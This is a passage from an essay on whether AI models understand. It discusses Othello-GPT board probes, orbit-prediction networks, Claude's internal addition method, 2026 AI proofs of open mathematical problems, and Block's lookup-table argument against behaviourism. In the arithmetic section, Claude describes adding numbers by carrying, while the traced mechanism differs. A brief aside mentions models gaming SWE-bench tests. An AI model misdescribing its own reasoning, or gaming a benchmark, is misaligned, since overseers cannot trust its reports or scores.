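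A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. The heat of a computer chip carries some information about which program is running, but the program doesn't use the heat. To test whether the model used the information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of a single square changed, for instance from white to black, and let the model finish its computation.

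Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, and it is Black's turn. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc turns black, the move no longer traps anything in that row, so it is illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. A model that uses the board should stop predicting the move, even though the list of earlier moves hasn't changed.

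Othello-GPT did this in nearly every case. Li and colleagues compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. Across 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not arise in any legal game, so the model had never trained on a game that reached it. It averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. These results are much better evidence of a world model than the probe's accuracy, because they show that the representation affects the predicted moves in the way the rules require.

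Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But the choice of training games matters. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. It had far fewer training games, and expert play may also have contributed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) explains that chess experts avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a model that learns only to predict their next move cannot tell the two apart.

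### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by asking whether a model's knowledge helps it learn new tasks. They had in mind the step from Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, to Newton, whose laws explained the ellipses and much else.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

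Under Newton's laws, a planet's path depends only on its current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and its star. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relied on this state when it learned something new. They call the method an inductive bias probe, because an inductive bias is a tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. It has five steps:

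1. Make 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. Every example pairs a stretch of orbit with a number that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of positions, velocities and masses. The weights differ from one dataset to the next.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Have every copy predict the number for orbits outside its dataset.
4. Measure how closely the predictions for any two orbits agree across the copies.
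5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

For two orbits *x* and *x*′, the measure in the fourth step is

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −average over datasets *D* of (*m*_D(*x*) − *m*_D(*x*′))²

where *m*_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D*. If the copies rely on the state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same number from each copy, and *I* should be close to zero. The method doesn't require any particular answer, since many rules fit 100 examples. The network did badly. It often gave similar numbers to orbits in very different states, and different numbers to orbits in similar states.

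Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity and had a program search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions, a technique called symbolic regression. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. The table shows two of them beside Newton's law, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance.

| Where the law comes from | Force is proportional to | If the distance doubles |
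|---|---|---|
| Newton | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² | Force falls to a quarter |
| Network, first sample | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) | Force may rise or fall |
| Network, second sample | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | No change |

Vafa and colleagues repeated the search with an oracle's predictions and found Newton's law in all five samples, so the method can recover the law when the predictions follow it.

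The odd formulas don't show that the network learned five different laws of gravity, though. Symbolic regression returns the best short formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, and different noise will produce different formulas. The task was also harder for the network than for the oracle. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the network couldn't infer that mass from the orbit, because heavy and light planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and got a force proportional to *m*₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

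They had similar results with Othello. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. A model that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need a more accurate board than that. These mistakes can be reconciled with the Othello-GPT results. If a probe's errors are independent and it gets 98.3% of squares right, it will get all 64 right only about a third of the time (0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 0.33).

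One of their Othello results suggests that the inductive bias probe is too strict. The probe measures whether a model treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, as a model that relies on the board should. A perfect score is 1. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. Yet when both learned to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained model got 95.6% right and the other got 75.4%. Othello training had evidently taught the first model something about the board that it could use in a new task.

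### Ellipses or forces

In 2026 several groups changed the orbit experiment and got different results. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the problem came from how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, the representations only roughly matched the order of the bins. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds, which is a poor basis for working out distances.

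Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to them during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws require only two. Over a short time step Δ*t*, and with the star at the origin,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (*GM*/*r*³) × current × Δ*t*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the star's mass. Take *GM* = 1, Δ*t* = 0.2, a planet now at (1, 0) and a previous position of (0.980, −0.199). The formula puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199) next, which is correct to three decimal places for a circular orbit.

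When the network could use only two positions, probes recovered the gravitational force from its activations with an *R*² of about 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit), and the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.9. With 100 positions the results were reversed, at about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

This shows that a general-purpose network can learn different regularities from the same data, depending on its design. It is weaker evidence that the two-position network discovered forces. In the formula above, the pull of gravity is approximately a simple combination of the previous, current and next positions. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the other two will therefore have an approximation of the force available as a by-product. Liu and colleagues read the activations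 but, unlike Li and colleagues, did not report changing them to see whether the predicted path changed to match.

The Keplerian network also made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer selecting by prediction error would choose it over the Newtonian one. If understanding means knowing the forces, this supports Burr's complaint about headline scores, but an ellipse is hardly a spurious pattern. The preference for simple solutions that Wilson describes doesn't obviously favour forces either, since both descriptions are simple. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but present this as speculation.

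Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, objected to the test instead of the training. They argued that fine-tuning had damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. In one of Vafa and colleagues' tests, the network had to predict the direction of the force as well as its strength, and all the examples came from our own solar system, where the star's mass never varies. When Internò and colleagues repeated this test, fine-tuning on such data weakened the network's representations of speed and distance but left mass intact. (The five odd formulas came from a separate test with 10,000 solar systems, so a lack of variety in the examples is a less likely explanation for them.)

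Internò and colleagues instead left the network's weights unchanged and trained a simple probe on its activations. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a probe that received only the raw positions. So the original network contained a good deal of information about force. But the probe was still off by about 25% on average, and the formula that best described its output only approximated Newton's law, with an unexplained remainder added to 1/*r*². The probe's results also don't show that the network could use the information in a new task, which was what Vafa and colleagues wanted to know.

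Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that none of their networks had learned to predict well, and simple probes recovered little information about energy from them. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy was 0.71, because the network had learned to predict energy during the fine-tuning that was meant to test it.

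Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept next-token prediction but also trained the network to report a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. Over five training runs, this lowered the average squared error of its predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Another version used positions measured relative to the star and learned how its own activations should change from one moment to the next. After the same fine-tuning on a few forces, the average cosine between its predicted force directions and the true ones was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network. A perfect cosine is 1, and 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. Better orbit predictions therefore still left the network far from a full understanding of forces,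 although this comparison rests on one training run.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) used a different type of network and recovered Kepler's law relating an orbit's size to its period. Under this law, an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size raised to the power −1.5, and the network's internal frequencies gave an exponent of −1.4991. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated orbits already obey the law, so any network that reproduces each orbit's period will match it. The researchers also had to know which two quantities to compare.

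Chatbots are trained on text about Newton's law, but they may not recognise it in data. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were poor, though this was a small test of models that are now well out of date. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its own experiments in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws. It correctly found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance rather than to its square, but it missed a second force that pushed everything north.

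### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models also learn arithmetic by predicting text, and researchers can compare the method a model learns with the standard one people use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two routes at once, one that roughly estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly.

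The last digits, 6 and 9, add up to 15, so the sum ends in 5. Suppose the rough estimate is 92. The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer, so the answer is 95. The method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would give 85, which is wrong by ten.

When someone asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing it. Claude gave a correct explanation of how to add the numbers, but not of how it had got the right answer itself. This supports Queloz and Beckmann's warning that being able to explain something and being able to do it may be only loosely connected in a language model.

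The size of a sum and its last digit are both relevant, and together they determine the answer if the estimate is close enough, so the two-route method is not a shortcut. The last-digit route is addition on a clock with ten hours, much like the task that Nanda and colleagues' network learned. The whole method is a valid algorithm that includes a rule of thumb. Its weakness is that the estimate has to stay within 5 of the true sum however large the numbers are, while the school method works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar reliance on rough size in Llama3-8B, but found no single exact procedure for subtraction.

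So Claude had done more than memorise a table of sums, but it probably hadn't learned a general method for mental addition. A benchmark of two-digit sums could not distinguish its method from the one taught in school, but a test with longer sums might, especially if the errors tended to be multiples of ten.

### The limits of looking inside

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short and simple prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025, people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Because the method misses part of the computation, it is risky to conclude that a model did not do something. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, Claude described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Claude may not have done the calculation,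 or it may have done it in a part of the computation that the method missed.

Interventions are less vulnerable to this problem because they test a specific prediction. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Anthropic replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model must have used the state as an intermediate step, whatever else it was doing.

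Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes on Othello-GPT. The probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, so the team concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes work well if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues can only test a network for a world model they specified in advance. If a network organised orbits by some quantity that physicists don't use, it would fail their test.

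Longer texts are harder still. Anthropic wrote that it would have to improve both the method and the way it makes sense of the results before it could follow the thousands of words that reasoning models write before they answer. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his interpretability team had moved to a more pragmatic approach, based on testable tasks that bear on the safety of existing models. That change of plan does not undermine the results on Othello or addition. But unless the tools improve a great deal, nobody will settle what a frontier model understands by reading off all of its mechanisms. (Whether anyone needs to know the mechanism before attributing thought is a separate question.)

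### Degrees of understanding

Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a simple training objective need not produce a simple system. They are responding to the claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot do more than reproduce patterns. Othello-GPT is a good example. It was trained to predict the next move, and it developed a representation of the board that it used correctly even in positions that no legal game can reach.

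*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that understanding comes in degrees. On its account, Kepler understood the planets better once he could derive their observed positions from a compact geometric model. The paper describes a hypothetical inventor who presents Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network that predicts the planets. One version of the machine maps dates directly to angles in the sky, while another derives the angles from an internal geometric model. Both could make the same predictions, but the second contains much more of what Kepler discovered. By this standard, a network that represents ellipses understands more about orbits than a list of past positions would, and one that used Newton's law would understand more still.

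The best case against this rests on what the internal structure allows a model to do. Newton could explain Kepler's ellipses and apply the same law to the tides, but the orbit network could not reliably predict forces even after training on examples of them. On this view, experimenters who find traces of force in its activations are using their own knowledge of physics to extract them, and the network itself has learned only as much structure as its predictions required. Incomplete internal boards that still give the right legal moves fit this view well.

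This is a serious objection to crediting the orbit network with Newtonian mechanics, although some of the network's failures probably came from the fine-tuning. The objection is weaker against Othello-GPT, because the interventions show that the model uses its internal representation of the board, and a similar model's training helped it answer new questions about the discs. If understanding means reliable use in new tasks, Othello-GPT has some understanding of the board, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has some understanding of addition. The orbit network understands how planets move, but nobody has shown that it understands the forces behind that motion.

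## Proofs of open problems in 2026: results with no answer key

Vafa and colleagues could compare their network's formulas with Newton's law because they already knew the law. An open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model cannot have memorised one. This makes the AI proofs of 2026 the hardest results to explain if frontier models only fit patterns.

The problem does have to be open, though. In October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions in papers he hadn't known about. The famous problems that AI solved in 2026 are very unlikely to have had overlooked solutions in the literature, because specialists had been working on them for decades.

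### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose three unknown times on a 12-hour clock must obey three rules: *y* is 3 hours after *x*, *z* is 4 hours after *y*, and *x* is 5 hours after *z*. These gaps add up to 12 hours, which leads back to the starting time, so all three rules can hold together. If the last gap were 6 hours instead of 5, at least one rule would have to fail.

This is a small unique game, a set of rules in which a value for one unknown fixes the value of another. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find. You pick a value for one unknown, follow the rules to the rest, and try the next value if that fails. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when only nearly all the rules can hold. On a clock with enough hours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish a game in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at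 most 1% can. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others that most experts think have none.)

Khot's conjecture matters because it implies that many other problems are hard too. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

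An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026. People had supplied the question and two decades of theory around it. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), counts 372 results in the release. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

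When Aaronson wrote about the release the next day, people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. In her first impressions, which she texted to him, she called the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI, and said it had irrelevant citations and parts that made no sense to her. She also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

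A code here is a way of writing each unknown's value as a long string of bits, so that a tester can detect a bad string by reading only a few of them. The standard one, the long code, has a bit for every possible yes-or-no question about the value. Ten possible values therefore require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, bits. A noise test checks that the answers to two slightly different questions usually agree. Moshkovitz recognised neither the long code nor the short code, a compressed version of it, and described what she saw as "some crazy recursive construction". She formed these impressions in one evening, but an expert can often tell that the usual building blocks are missing before following the whole argument.

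### The cheapest way to connect a network

Three computer scientists understood another of the year's proofs well enough to simplify it. Suppose a link between towns A and B costs 1, one between B and C costs 2, and one between A and C costs 3. The cheapest way to connect all three towns is to build the first two links, which form a minimum spanning tree. To find one in a larger network, you can add links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop.

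That method always works, but sorting *m* links takes time proportional to *m* log *m*. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a method that takes time proportional to *m* on average, but it relies on random choices. For decades, no one knew whether a method could be as fast without them. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that is as fast and makes no random choices.

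Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the three researchers described the main ideas behind their result as "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. Another paper from the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cites the result and acknowledges help from the same model with some of its own proofs.

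### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula, li(*x*), estimates how many there are up to *x*. For a million it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how wrong such estimates can be. If *N*(*x*) is the true count, one consequence is that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

|*N*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8π

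At a million, the limit is about 550 and the actual error is 130. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero. All of these points, apart from some that are well understood, should lie on a single line.

An unreleased version of Claude tried to prove this in the summer of 2026 and failed but, as Anthropic reported, it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

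The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem about polynomials. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function is zero at a point. For example, (*x* − 1)³ is zero three times over at *x* = 1. You can detect multiplicity by differentiating the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

By his own account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting, and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Ideas from the simpler setting led him and Claude to consider a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. He writes that he has little mastery of some of the theory involved, and that he presented the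 argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

The human-readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only a Lean version. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's own guide for human readers had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

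### A score that is also the goal

A proof checker also gives a score, 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects it, and anyone can keep trying until they get a 1. The checker tests whether there is a chain of valid steps from accepted assumptions to the statement. That is all a proof is, so a valid proof counts even if someone reached it by luck or by an ugly route. The score therefore avoids the problem Goodhart's law describes, where people find ways to get a score without the thing it stands for, much as a model can pass some SWE-bench tests by remembering the name of a function.

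A system could still take a shortcut by exploiting a flaw in the formal statement or the proof checker. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more about the statement, since someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly and so check a different one. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a careless translation of a hard conjecture about differences could be trivial to prove.

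Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, had listed four questions to ask about any such proof eight days before Alpöge's release, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them one by one:

1. The formal statement is correct. It already belonged to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
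2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

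Few benchmarks get anything like this scrutiny. But the check guarantees only that the theorem is true, and doesn't reward clarity. If developers get what they select for, we should expect proofs that are correct but hard to read, and Moshkovitz and Alpöge both describe such proofs. This gives Burr's incentive claim some support even here, because people still have to extract whatever conceptual insight the proofs contain. Sometimes they can do this quickly. In October, experts worked out the ideas in an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

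### Searching with a checker

Blind search cannot explain these results, so the models can't be finding proofs with little understanding by trying huge numbers of arguments until a checker accepts one. If a proof needs 50 steps and there are ten valid moves at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need over 200 trillion times the age of the universe. The checker would help little, because it rejects only errors, and valid moves can still lead to dead ends. A model that finds a proof in hours must therefore be good at judging which steps are useful.

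A more plausible version is that the models make well-informed guesses and fail often. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) reproduces an August comment by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed that the most notable results by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples. Guessing and checking should work best for such results, since a single success settles the question. The Unique Games proof fits his observation in part, because it depends on constructing a new code. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit, because it is a claim about infinitely many zeros and no example could prove it.

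Companies also choose which results to publish. When OpenAI announced an earlier set of ten solutions, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The published proofs are therefore weak evidence of how often the models succeed. They may also overrepresent problems that happen to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, accepts that this suspicion was reasonable for the earlier results. He argues that it no longer is, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the challenge to watch (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

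The checker limits what we can infer about understanding from a finished proof. If understanding a concept means using it reliably, the number of mistakes matters, and a checked proof doesn't show the failed attempts before it. A model that misused theta lifts nine times out of ten, and corrected itself after each rejection, could end up with the same Lean file as one that never misused them. The proofs are therefore very strong evidence that models can use advanced concepts correctly in new ways, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably.

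### Old methods in new combinations

OpenAI explains that the unit-distance result applied algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in extensions of the whole numbers, to a question in geometry. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Stepanov's method is older still. A sceptic could call all of this recombination. Gasarch jokes that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly.

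The joke works because most human mathematics also combines known ideas. If pattern fitting includes working out how long a chain of theta lifts should be to stand in for multiplicity, it is hard to think of a proof that it would exclude. Roberts and Pashler's objection to flexible theories then applies to the complaint itself, which would fit any result a model could produce. (Burr made his remark in May, before any of the three proofs, so he was not trying to explain them away.)

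A narrower, testable version of the complaint is that models only rearrange methods from their training data. The Unique Games proof is the best evidence against this, if a full reading confirms Moshkovitz's first impression of the new code. The spanning-tree method and the Riemann proof are harder to classify until specialists have worked out which parts are new.

These results may not carry over to work that nobody can check mechanically. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but a mathematician still has to judge whether a theorem is worth proving, and no proof checker like Lean can test that judgment. In Epoch AI's research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, and even the best models still fail some easy questions about pictures.

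### Correct papers and the people who submit them

A correct result is also becoming weaker evidence that a person understands the work. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for 2027 allow authors to use AI but limit them to five papers each. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. By November the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for previous editions.

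Until recently, a correct proof of a hard theorem was excellent evidence that its author understood it, because almost no one could produce one otherwise. Alpöge's candour about the Riemann proof shows how far that has changed. The video provides some evidence of understanding, since people who can explain a proof usually understand it. An explanation from a language model would be weaker evidence if Queloz and Beckmann are right that explaining a concept and using it are only loosely connected in such models. GPT-6 Astra has already given an explanation of this kind. When Moshkovitz asked it what the noise test in the Unique Games proof was supposed to guarantee, it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper.

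## The lookup-table machine: whether behaviour can establish thought

The idea of judging understanding from someone's answers is much older than the STOC videos. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a conversation test. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine for, say, an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

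Turing thought that passing would be enough, but not that it was necessary. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail. (A person imitating a machine would fail too, he pointed out, because of slow and inaccurate arithmetic.)

Some language models now pass the Turing test. In a study from May 2026, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a personality (Popular AI, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, 2026). A perfect imitation of a person would be picked 50% of the time. The extra 23 points suggest that the judges were going partly by manner, and the models were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants.

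In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist, to show how easily a program's manner can fool people. It had about 200 lines of code and worked by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

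### Block's machine

Block wanted to refute the best version of Turing's idea, so he first removed the judge from it. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being clever. He specifies a capacity because a thinking person may be paralysed or may prefer to seem stupid. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

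This version avoids the objections that had led most philosophers to give up behaviourism about pain, such as that an actor can fake pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly, in every possible conversation, without being intelligent, but Block's machine is meant to do so.

Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on. The argument then runs as follows:

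1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a list of the sensible ones is possible in principle.
2. A machine with this list can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.
3. The machine only matches and copies sentences, which is not thinking.
4. Something can therefore have the capacity for sensible conversation without thinking.
5. Whether a system thinks therefore depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

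If any step is open to challenge, it is the third. Block supports it by asking who deserves the credit if the machine makes a clever pun. The programmers would say that one of them had thought of it. But he thinks the machine would lack intelligence even if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, because it would still only be searching a list. Anyone who insists that it thinks would have to say that searching a good enough list is thinking.

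If the argument works, it refutes behaviourism about intelligence, but it doesn't show that machines can't think or that thinkers must work as people do. Block says that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own. He also imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing replies, and he admits that he can't say what makes information processing rich enough to count as intelligent.

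It doesn't threaten the intelligence of other people either, unless they are lookup tables. Block replies to this possibility that his readers can think of objections to his paper even though nobody recorded the paper and the objections in advance and put them in the readers' heads.

### How big the list would be

A 200-word conversation using a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 50,000²⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

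Most of those sequences are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. If the machine instead stores a tree with a single reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences add branches, but there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ of them. If each stored reply took up one atom, the universe would have room for replies to the judge's first five sentences (10⁷⁵ branches) but not the sixth (10⁹⁰).

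Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist claims to define intelligence, and a definition fails if something unintelligent could meet it, even if nobody could ever build such a thing. The behaviourist could amend the definition so that intelligence means giving sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block, who credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with pressing this on him, answers that the amendment concedes his point because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

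### What the argument leaves open

Block is right that the amendment gives up behaviourism. But someone who gives up behaviourism can still learn a great deal from behaviour about whether an actual machine thinks. Doctors rightly treat a fever as evidence of infection, even though a fever isn't an infection and can occur without one. Similarly, sensible conversation may be excellent evidence of thinking even if thinking doesn't consist in it.

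The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a system that doesn't think would be to converse sensibly, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Block's machine shows that such a system is possible, but the list it needs is too large for any real machine to work that way. If Burr's phrase "behaviourist-style evidence" means that no record of behaviour could ever justify a belief about thought, Block's argument doesn't support him.

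Language models are not lookup tables. A model with 8 billion weights can store an estimated 3.6 gigabytes. If it filled that space with ready-made replies of 100 bytes each, it would hold 36 million, enough to answer fewer than one in 20 million of Block's possible opening sentences. A model a thousand times larger could still answer fewer than one in 20,000.

This is only limited help, because there are many other ways to produce a reply without much thought. Block suggests a hybrid machine that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as real people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Researchers have found a mixture of recall, shortcuts and general rules in language models that is somewhat like this hybrid, though far more capable. To conclude that a machine thinks because it isn't a lookup table, we would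 also need to know that no feasible alternative could do as well without thinking.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin presses this point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, writing that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe. His argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. He can still fairly say that the size of Block's list doesn't settle that question.

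Block also describes machines that avoid the problem of size. One contains a complete theory of your psychology and uses it to calculate what you would say next, so it needs no list and could go on for years. Block doubts that calculating what a thinker would say is itself thinking, though he concedes that his case here is incomplete. The example is relevant to language models because they are first trained to predict what people write. But intuitions about such machines are easy to manipulate. Block reports that the philosopher William Lycan suggested imagining yourself the size of a molecule inside someone's brain. You would see molecules bouncing about and might find it just as hard to believe that anyone was thinking.

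### Clever Hans and the right kind of test

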